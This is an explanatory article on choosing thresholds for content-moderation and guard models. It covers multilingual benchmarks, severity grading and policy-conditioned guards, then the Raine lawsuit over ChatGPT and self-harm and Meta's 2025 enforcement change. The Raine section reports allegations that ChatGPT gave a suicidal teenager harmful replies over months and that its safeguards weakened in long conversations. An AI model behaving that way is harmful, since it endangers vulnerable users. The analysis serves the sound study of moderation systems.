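The general and cultural-topic parts of the benchmark have roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which favours a low threshold, so 0.1 may not be the right setting for a live service. Suppose lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises recall from 60% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 10%. On a test set that is half harmful, F1 rises from 0.74 to 0.84. If only 1% of messages are harmful, the same change lowers F1 from 0.34 to 0.14 and adds about 40 false flags for each additional harmful message caught.

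Published figures also differ in how researchers chose the threshold. *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal F1", the F1 at the threshold that gives the highest score. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, ShieldGemma 9B has an optimal F1 of 69.4%. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.0% for the same model and benchmark, presumably at a fixed threshold. If so, the default lowered F1 by only 2.4 points there, and the large effect in the Southeast Asian test may not carry over to other texts.

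### One threshold in several languages

Suppose an abusive word scores 0.10 in Hindi and its English equivalent scores 0.97. Any threshold between those values catches the English word but misses the Hindi one. Whether a lower threshold for Hindi would help depends on how harmless Hindi texts score. If they score around 0.01, a threshold of 0.08 catches the abuse and flags few harmless texts. If many of them also score 0.10, the guard isn't ranking the abuse above harmless text, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

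Scores can also be too high in other languages. *From One to Many* (2024) reports a small test of Perspective API on 50 toxic English sentences and their translations. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese than in English, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese. *Toxic Bias* (2023) also found that Perspective API rated German text as more toxic. A threshold chosen on English comments would therefore remove more from a German forum than from an English one. Researchers have nevertheless used the usual cutoff in other languages. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), for example, applied a 50% cutoff to Perspective API's scores for Hindi.

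Uneven training data probably cause much of this. Google generated ShieldGemma's synthetic training examples in English only, so the model's ability to judge a Thai text comes mostly from the general language model it is built on. In a language with few safety examples, an insult may raise the score less than its English equivalent does. The guard may also fail to recognise the insult, which makes it worse at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. In the Southeast Asian test, average precision for prompts was 5 to 6 points lower than in English, and it was lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Because that measure uses no threshold, setting a separate threshold for each language could not have closed the gap.

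The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba compared guards on a larger set of languages in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Its own guard can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" and "unsafe". Strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. These are the F1 scores for prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual test set:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Average of 30 other languages |
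|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94% | 81% | 17% | 53% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92% | 91% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75% | 62% | 44% | 55% | 44% |

WildGuard's English result does not predict its performance in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 is consistent across languages but mediocre in all of them. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowers its score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, apparently because it labels much more of the harmful Arabic text "controversial". A company that tested the loose mode in English would badly underestimate how much harmful text the guard misses in Arabic.

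### Scores that leave nothing to tune

A threshold can separate two texts only if their scores differ. The three guard models that Tasawong and colleagues examined often scored sensitive texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, instead of giving them the middling scores the researchers expected. Such a guard gives texts that divide annotators scores as extreme as those it gives texts on which annotators all agree.

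The problem was worse in GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the model's scores were at zero or one, and that it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A hypothetical guard model illustrates how such a collapse can happen. It assigns a score of 1 to 85% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones, and 0 to everything else, so every threshold between 0 and 1 flags the same texts. The only way to reduce its false-positive rate to 1% is to discard nine out of ten flags at random, which also reduces its recall from 85% to 8.5%.

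The likely cause is that the verdict comes last. By then the guard has written a paragraph in favour of one answer, so the verdict is almost certain, however doubtful the original text was. An operator could instead run the reasoning several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score. But when Na repeated the reasoning, only 2.5% of the verdicts on texts and 7.8% of those on images changed, so very few texts would get a score other than 0 or 1.

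Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, produces its score in one step, without written reasoning. Its average calibration error was 4.3 percentage points, and it took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about ten seconds for the reasoning guard. Its F1 was slightly higher than the reasoning guard's on responses (77.3% against 76.6%) and lower on prompts (75.9% against 78.7%). Na tested only one family of reasoning guards, so scores from other families may be better spread.

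ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a chatbot's answer after every sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. One false flag stops an answer, so the risk of stopping a harmless one grows with each check, just as false flags added up over the 25 continuations in RealToxicityPrompts. A threshold that suits one check of a finished answer may be much too low for checks after every sentence.

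*ProbGuard* (August 2026) proposes an even earlier check. It uses the probabilities the chatbot gave to possible words in its first few steps to estimate how likely the rest of the answer is to be unsafe. This estimate is a calibrated probability instead of a fixed label, so an operator can still choose the threshold for stopping an answer.

### A middle grade and a scale of severity

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" grade is meant for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or on a service's rules. Few training examples had that label, so the Qwen team applied it to more. The team split the data into two halves and trained two models on each half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned towards "safe" and the other towards "unsafe". Both models then judged the other half of the data, and the team labelled a text controversial when they disagreed. The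 grade therefore marks texts near a model's decision boundary, which may not be the texts people disagree about.

The two modes help when services have different rules. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 69% in strict mode and 83% in loose mode. On Aegis, a benchmark with stricter labels, strict mode scored higher, at 91% compared with 76% for loose mode.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the model an average of 90.0% on seven English prompt benchmarks, counting the better of its two modes on each. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an older guard. The higher figure has some meaning, because a service that knows its own rules can choose the right mode, but it applies only if the service chooses correctly every time.

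Two modes still give only coarse control. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict rule counts only benign texts as safe, the moderate rule also allows low-severity texts, and the loose rule allows everything below high severity. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each guard under each rule, using other texts. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83% under the strict rule to 75% under the moderate rule and 67% under the loose one.

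Part of this decline comes from the benchmark itself, because half of the texts are unsafe under the strict rule and only a quarter under the loose one. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 66.7% under the strict rule and 40% under the loose one. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.7% under the strict rule, which suggests that its best threshold was so low that it flagged everything.

A guard's score, like a toxicity score, does not measure severity, so raising the threshold does not reliably stop the guard from flagging mild violations. Ding and colleagues therefore trained FlexGuard to rate severity from 0 to 100. With tuned thresholds, its F1 on prompts was 84%, 83% and 78% under the three rules.

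FlexGuard may have had an advantage because the same language model probably rated the severity of its training texts and drafted the benchmark labels, which people then corrected. The evidence is that the published agreement between model and humans is identical in both cases, at 69.9% for prompts and 63.2% for responses. The benchmark is in English only.

### Changing the policy instead of the threshold

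OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. A developer gives the model a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A gaming forum could use it to enforce a ban on discussing cheating without collecting thousands of labelled posts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells developers to bring their own definitions and thresholds, so a developer can make the guard stricter by rewriting a sentence of the policy.

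The model often makes mistakes when it applies several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version judged a text correctly under every supplied policy 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. This measure is strict, because one error makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47% overall.

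OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the model, which is slow and expensive to run on everything. For areas such as biology and self-harm, the company first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall, then sends the texts they flag to its reasoning tool. The first threshold has to be low because a harmful text that the first classifier misses never reaches the reasoning tool. False flags at that stage use computing time but do not have to block anyone's message.

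Rewriting a policy helps only if the model changes its verdicts to match. In September 2026, Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* by having four language models judge the same texts under three criteria. The criteria were whether the wording was offensive, whether the author intended harm, and whether the text contained usable instructions or details that someone could imitate.

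The models detected offensive wording much more reliably than harmful intent. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 detected 94% of the texts that were unsafe by wording but only 33% of those unsafe by intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% and 25%, respectively. Both were still more than 90% accurate on intent, because few comments were unsafe by that criterion.

The models also tended to give the same verdict when the criterion changed. A question can express a wish to hurt someone without containing any instructions, so it is unsafe if the criterion is intent but safe if the criterion is instructions. Among ToxicChat messages for which those two criteria required different verdicts, GPT-5.2 gave both correct verdicts 17% of the time, and the other three models did worse. If a developer narrows a policy to cover only instructions, the guard may keep flagging angry questions.

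The correct answers in this study are partly automatic. GPT-4.1 rated six features of each text, and fixed rules turned the ratings into verdicts. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with those verdicts 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. The exact recall figures may therefore be off, but errors in the verdicts are probably too few to explain a recall of 25% or 33%. Newer models may follow criteria better.

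A clear policy also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When Tasawong and colleagues told models to consider a country's norms, a version of Gemma trained extensively on Southeast Asian texts improved by 7.3 points on taboo prompts in the local languages. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse with the same instruction.

### Harm in technical language

Professional fields pose a similar problem. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset because of its risk. A request for ways to hide large haircuts is a request for help with deception, but a guard that doesn't know the term may take it for an ordinary question. Choi and colleagues built a test set of 2,275 such examples from finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them, and kept the examples on which at least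 two of three other language models agreed about the category. F1 scores for prompts were as follows:

| System | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2% | 39% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74% | 69% | 68% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| ExpGuard 7B | 94% | 91% | 95% |

Perspective API failed almost completely because its developers built it to score rudeness, and these prompts are polite. ShieldGemma's results also reflect its scope, since its policy covers dangerous content, including some medical harm, but has no category for financial fraud. Lowering either system's threshold would be a poor substitute for adding a category that covers the harm.

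ExpGuard, the researchers' own guard, had an advantage because it was trained on examples made the same way as the test. When they left out the specialised examples, its overall F1 on prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's 84.4%. The extra training clearly helped on this test, though questions from real bankers or patients may differ from the test prompts.

Some of the prompts missed on this test are not clearly harmful. For example, one financial prompt labeled harmful asks how to bet on both sides of an event at different bookmakers for a guaranteed profit, which is not always illegal, as the paper notes. Co-authors who work in banking checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the language models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for prompts. No doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal labels.

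## ChatGPT and self-harm: scores recorded in the Raine case

A lawsuit in California includes the moderation scores that one person's ChatGPT conversations allegedly received over several months. Such records are rarer than tests of guard models, which pool thousands of texts by many writers. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and later confided in it about his mental health. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT's design had led to his death. The scores appear in the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, wrote to persuade a court, so they are one side's allegations, not established facts.

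### The alleged scores

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The system allegedly flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. The last image Adam uploaded, on the morning he died, scored 0% for self-harm.

The complaint presents these scores as OpenAI's own record from the time of the conversations. But OpenAI also offers its moderation service to outside developers, so a law firm could have scored the messages later, and the paragraphs that list the scores do not specify who ran the classifier or when. Scores from a later run would show how some version of the classifier rates the messages, not what OpenAI could have known that spring. It is also unclear whether the 377 include ChatGPT's replies, which matters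 because a high score is a reason to help the user if the user wrote the message, but a reason to block the message if ChatGPT did.

The rise in flags may partly reflect a rise in use. Edelson PC alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a chat means a message, 300 a day is 2,100 a week, and 20 flagged messages are about 1% of that. In the winter, he could plausibly have had about 250 messages a week, and two or three flags would also be about 1%. A rule based on the number of flagged messages would therefore have detected a steep rise, while one based on their share might have detected no change.

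The complaint also cites OpenAI documentation that lists the moderation service's accuracy on self-harm content as up to 99.8%. That figure reveals little about how much self-harm content the service misses, because a filter that flagged nothing would have been 99.96% accurate on the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled.

### What a threshold could have caught

Suppose OpenAI had tied an action, such as alerting a human reviewer, to the self-harm score. By the Raines' figures, each threshold would have covered this much of the record:

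| Threshold for action | Messages covered | Share of the 377 flagged | Last image covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23 | 6% | No |
| 0.5 | 181 | 48% | No |
| Any flag | 377 | 100% | No |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would have added 158 messages. The system still flagged the other 196, which scored 0.5 or less, so its threshold must have been below 0.5 for at least some kinds of self-harm content.

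This record can't show how many false flags would have come with catching the 158 extra messages, because it covers one person and the number depends on everyone else who writes about suicide, including novelists, nurses and grieving relatives. The 158 were threshold misses if most messages scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 come from people in danger. Otherwise, a service might reasonably have kept the higher threshold.

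However, a service can notice that a person is in danger without catching every message. If each flagged message independently had a 6% chance of scoring above 0.9, there would be a 71% chance of at least one such score after 20 messages and a 95% chance after 50. Even the strictest threshold in the table would therefore probably have identified Adam as at risk before his death. It is unclear how early this would have happened, because the totals do not include the dates of the 23 highest-scoring messages.

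False flags add up in the same way. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, someone in no danger who sends 2,100 messages a week has an 88% chance of at least one false flag that week, compared with 2% for someone who sends 20. A rule that acts on a single flag would mostly find heavy users.

Requiring ten flags in a week would reduce the heavy user's risk of a false alarm to less than 1 in 10,000 if errors were independent. By the Raines' figures, Adam would have passed ten flags a week by April. But errors are not independent, because a novelist working on a chapter about suicide may trigger dozens of flags in an afternoon. A reviewer could often recognise the novel, which is one reason to alert a person instead of closing the account automatically.

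Only a threshold of zero would flag an image that scored zero, and it would also flag every other image on the service. If the 0% was rounded, a very low threshold might have flagged this image, along with a huge number of harmless ones.

The Raines allege that the same system had recognised injuries in earlier photographs. The last photograph showed no injury, and its meaning came from the conversation. They also allege that ChatGPT's reply acknowledged that meaning. If so, the reply drew on information that the image score did not reflect. Whether this was a ranking miss or a scope miss depends on what OpenAI built the image classifier to recognise.

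### From detection to response

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, however high his messages scored. If they are right, a lower flagging threshold would have produced more flags without changing the outcome. Most of the alleged failure would then be an action-rule miss, since the scores distinguished his messages from others but OpenAI's systems didn't respond sufficiently.

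Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have intervened, since ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and to generate some images of public figures. The comparison with books is weak because a chatbot can learn in training to refuse a request without a separate classifier. Such a refusal therefore does not show that OpenAI had a rule connecting moderation scores to an action.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said that it automatically blocked replies its classifiers identified as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. OpenAI also said it sent conversations to human reviewers when it detected a user planning to harm other people. For users at risk of harming themselves, the post described supportive replies and referrals to crisis lines. To protect users' privacy,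 OpenAI said, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot should end conversations about self-harm. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's instructions originally required it to refuse requests about self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. A flat refusal can turn away someone who has told nobody else. But a chatbot that keeps talking with someone for months can replace people who could help, as the Raines say happened with their son.

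Different responses call for different thresholds, so a single threshold for "self-harm" doesn't settle most of the decision about how to respond. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.01. Contacting a teenager's parents by mistake can do real damage, for instance if the teenager has confided something about them. If that mistake is a quarter as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.2. Both figures assume the scores are calibrated.

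### What single messages leave out

A classifier that scores messages separately can be right about each one and still miss the person's situation. Suppose 1 in 500 users is in a suicidal crisis. Over a month, one user writes that he has stopped seeing his friends, that he is giving away his guitar, that he wonders whether his parents would blame themselves if something happened to him, and that he feels calm for the first time in weeks. Assume each statement is five times as common among people in crisis as among everyone else.

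Any one of these statements alone raises the probability of a crisis from 0.2% to about 1%. A classifier that gave it a low score would be well calibrated, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many people who are not in crisis, such as someone who is just selling a guitar. Together, the four statements multiply the odds by $5^4$, or 625. Odds of 1 to 499 become 625 to 499, a probability of about 56%.

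The 56% figure is too high because the calculation assumes that the statements are independent once we know whether the person is in crisis. For example, someone moving abroad for a new job might also give away a guitar and see less of his friends. Someone who reads the whole history can usually tell, because the job will come up in it too.

The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to analyse whole conversations, which would have revealed growing isolation, farewells and a timeline. They do not allege that OpenAI ran this analysis on Adam's account at the time. Their lawyers read the history knowing how it ended, which makes any pattern look clearer. Judging such a system would require running it on the histories of many other unhappy teenagers and counting how often it raised a false alarm.

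Some of the alleged signals are hard to interpret even with the full history. Edelson PC counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts do not distinguish harmful replies from ones that urge him to call a crisis line, although the complaint quotes many plainly harmful replies. The complaint's other figures, such as his average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March, mean little on their own but might help a reviewer who already had reason to worry.

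### OpenAI's account

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its filters had sometimes failed to block content they should have. It said this usually happened because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing" and that it was tuning the thresholds.

Tuning the thresholds helps only if the dangerous replies scored higher than most harmless ones. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to retrain the classifier or give it more context. The post gave no false-flag rates and no thresholds from before or after the tuning. It discussed content that OpenAI's systems should have blocked, which probably meant ChatGPT's output more than users' messages, so it is not an admission about the 377 flags.

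OpenAI described a separate weakness in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. This fault is in the chatbot, not in the classifier that scores its messages, but it makes a good classifier more important because the chatbot's own training has failed to prevent the unsafe answer.

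In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the terms of use, in part by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The company also argued that the complaint quoted selectively from the conversations.

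Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times while the number of flags grew and OpenAI took no stronger action. The referrals weaken any suggestion that the system failed to react at all, but they also raise the question of how many times a chatbot should repeat the same advice before something else happens.

### The lawsuit in December 2026

On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raines' suit with 11 other cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move, which the Raines opposed. The order also paused the cases until that judge took over. In the meantime, neither side could ask the court to force the other to hand over evidence. OpenAI's internal logs could settle whether the scores in the complaint date from the time of the conversations.

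Judge Ethan Schulman took charge of the group of lawsuits and approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Public reports mention no trial or verdict in the Raine case.

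One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Product liability law can hold a company responsible for a defective design even if it took reasonable care, so OpenAI would benefit if ChatGPT were classed as a service. If the product claims go ahead, California law allows a jury to weigh a design's risks against its benefits and the alternatives. The lawyers might then have to argue about the downsides for other users of a lower threshold or a different response.

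### Later changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in tests where users express an intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% in tests where they request self-harm instructions. Failures therefore fell by 47% and 44%, which are large reductions but smaller than the 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses that OpenAI announced for sensitive conversations in general.

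Language models graded the replies, so any harmful reply the grader missed would count as acceptable. The tests measured what the chatbot wrote, not how the moderation system scored it. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly and warned that the error rates, including the 11% failure rate, do not represent ordinary traffic.

The same warning weakens one of the Raines' arguments. They point out that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% for self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-prompt tests but 73.5% in its multi-turn tests. They attribute the drop to the longer conversations, but the lower figure appears to come from the same set of deliberately difficult tests, so harder examples may explain part of it. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is stronger evidence for the Raines' point.

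Conversations about suicide are a small share of all use, but there are many of them. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A blog post that accompanied the addendum put this at about 0.15% of weekly users and estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

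At that prevalence, 500 of every million messages would contain such signs. A filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 450 of them and wrongly flag 9,995 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Human reviewers could not read every flagged message on a service the size of ChatGPT. This is a practical argument for combining evidence across messages before involving a person.

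OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which carry context from one conversation to another. They address a gap the company had described in August 2025, when it was looking for ways to respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then started a new one. In the four-statement example, a summary could preserve the first three statements until the fourth arrived. It would help less if the system only summarised messages that had already scored high, because none of the four would have. A mistaken summary could also carry over into a user's conversations about other things.

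### A psychiatrist's ratings of 516 posts

Krishnan and colleagues found nearly the opposite of a tendency for classifiers to score people at serious risk too low. They studied 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist, one of the three researchers, assigned each post to one of four levels. The lowest was for posts with no sign of personal risk, such as a message from a worried friend. Next came passive thoughts of death or serious distress, then active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning. The highest was for a past or imminent attempt.

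The researchers converted the scores from OpenAI's moderation service into these levels in two ways. One used the higher of two self-harm scores, with cutoffs at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The other used a weighted average of three scores. They also gave several language models a prompt that defined the levels in clinical terms. The table shows the average F1 over the four levels and the F1 for separating the upper two levels from the lower two:

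| Method | F1, four levels | F1, high against low risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, fixed cutoffs | 0.377 | 0.850 |
| OpenAI moderation, weighted scores | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Simple word-based classifier trained on the posts | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o, clinical prompt | 0.509 | 0.724 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 0.562 | 0.836 |

The 0.860 is less impressive given that calling every post high-risk would give an F1 of 0.787, because the psychiatrist placed 335 of the 516 posts in the upper two levels. The moderation service beat that baseline, but so did a classifier that relied on word statistics.

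When it misgraded posts, it tended to choose the most severe level. With weighted scores, it put 69 of the 123 posts that showed planning, and 21 of the 54 with passive thoughts, in the category for attempts. A service that sent emergency help on that basis would alarm many people who needed a conversation or an appointment. Krishnan and colleagues warn that such overreaction can discourage people from confiding again and wear out the staff who handle the alerts.

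The cutoffs explain part of this tendency. The researchers set them by hand after looking at the scores. A higher cutoff for the top level would have put fewer posts there, but it would also have missed more real attempts, because posts about planning and posts about attempts had similar scores. Moderation scores do not measure severity, so a post that clearly describes passive thoughts can score as high as one that describes an emergency.

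One psychiatrist assigned all 516 labels and also wrote the clinical prompt, which gives the prompted language models an advantage. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts, and the first rated them again. No two of these new ratings of the same post differed by more than one level. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so the labels are expert judgments of the text and not measures of actual danger. Every post came from a crisis forum, so the study could not measure false flags on ordinary messages.

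These results cast doubt on underestimation as a general rule, but they do not contradict OpenAI's statement, which concerned content that its filters had failed to block. They are also compatible with the alleged scores in the Raine case. A classifier could overrate Reddit posts, which are often long and explain the writer's situation to strangers, and still underrate chatbot messages, which may depend on the earlier conversation.

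Length alone is unlikely to be the reason. On a second set of 405 single sentences written by clinicians, the moderation service again rated too many low-risk statements as severe, and its F1 for high risk fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. However, those sentences were written to be understood on their own, unlike a remark in the middle of a long conversation.

A service could use the moderation score to find messages about suicide and a clinically prompted language model to judge their severity. Krishnan and colleagues put the cost of Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1.05 per 1,000 posts. At that rate, judging the 10,445 flagged messages in the earlier example would cost about $11, compared with $1,050 for all one million. Including the conversation around each message would cost more but give the model context that a single message lacks. An image that scored zero would still not reach the language model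 unless another message in the same conversation had been flagged.

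## Meta's decision to require more confidence before removing posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised the thresholds of its moderation systems in 2025, knowing that they would miss more harmful posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change on 7 January in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025). He said the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking anything down, and described a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. He argued that, at Meta's scale, wrongly removing even 1% of posts would affect millions of people.

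Meta's filters had previously scanned for any violation of its rules. Under the new policy, they would focus on illegal content and severe violations. Zuckerberg mentioned drugs, terrorism and child exploitation as things Meta takes very seriously. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. Bullying seems to count as less severe, although Meta kept proactively hiding it from teenagers.

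Waiting for reports differs from raising a threshold because a harmful post that nobody reports stays up even if it would score high. This is an action-rule miss, and no threshold would catch it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information to work with, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

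Meta does not publish its thresholds, but they were already high. Rosen explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that lower thresholds would remove more posts by people describing or condemning the hate they had experienced. The Twitch audit found the same kind of error. Under the cost rule, raising a threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 (invented figures) means treating a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss, instead of four times.

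### Before and after the change

These figures are for Facebook, except for the last row, which covers Meta's removals in general:

| Measure | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct: posts acted on | more than 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Hateful conduct: share of views | not singled out | little changed |
| Bullying: share of views | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
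| Violent and graphic content: share of views | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |
| Estimated mistakes, all kinds of harm | 10–20% of removals (December) | about half as many in the US |

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports the 3.4 million figure and describes it as the lowest since 2018, so the previous quarter's figure must have been higher. Meta reported that prevalence stayed largely the same for most violations and named only bullying and violent content as exceptions, which implies little change for hateful conduct. Meta does not separate the three harms in its estimates of mistakes.

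The increase in bullying amounts to about 100 more views of bullying per million content views. Meta blamed the increase on a spike in such posts in March. The average does not reflect how unevenly people experience bullying, since one person may receive hundreds of abusive comments while most users see none.

Meta presented the fall in mistakes as a success. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that it was mainly a by-product of looking for fewer violations. If a company removes half as many posts and the same share of those removals are wrong, it makes half as many mistakes.

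The published figures give some support to SMEX's argument. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures for precision, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore still wrong, compared with one or two in ten in December 2024. If the same rates held in the United States, removals there would have had to fall by half to three quarters for mistakes to fall by 75%.

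That estimate is rough because it applies worldwide rates to one country and because the December figure left out Meta's actions against large spam attacks. Precision improved somewhat, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. Fewer wrongful removals also benefit the people who would have lost their posts, even if much of the reduction came from removing fewer posts overall.

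### New rules at the same time

In the same video, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop many restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Some posts that Meta would have removed in December 2024 were therefore allowed a few months later. Other posts still broke the rules but stayed up because they scored below the new threshold, nobody reported them, or Meta had switched off the classifier that used to find them. The fall in removals of hateful posts reflects both the change in rules and the change in enforcement.

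Prevalence can't separate them either, because it counts only views of posts that break the current rules. Suppose that hateful posts receive 100 of every million views under the old rules. Meta then allows posts that account for 40 of those views, so prevalence falls to 60 per million even though people see the same posts. If a higher threshold now lets through prohibited posts with another 40 views per million, prevalence returns to 100, but posts that the old rules prohibited now receive at least 140 of every million views.

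Meta could measure the effects of the new rules and the higher threshold separately. Reviewers could label a random sample of posts from before the change under both the old and new rules, and Meta could then apply both thresholds to those posts. Counting the posts that broke the old rules and would be removed only under the old threshold would show how much previously prohibited hate the higher threshold let through. Meta's integrity reports contain no such comparison.

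The January announcement did not relax the rules on violent and graphic content, so this category gives a better idea of what happened when enforcement changed. Its share of views on Facebook roughly tripled in a year and a half:

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
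| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The best evidence that the policy caused more misses is from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta itself blamed its efforts to reduce mistakes. Its response included improving its enforcement guidance. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a later fall of about 400 views of violent content per million, which coincided with an adjustment to its systems. This suggests that the systems could have found some of the content earlier. At least some of those views probably came from threshold or action-rule misses, although Meta did not say whether the adjustment included a lower threshold.

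However, the higher threshold did not cause the whole increase. Meta attributed most of the third-quarter jump to how reviewers labelled the sample, which can raise measured prevalence without changing what users see. Enforcement was also already changing before Zuckerberg's announcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) records a rise in violent content on Instagram at the end of 2024 as the company adjusted its detection.

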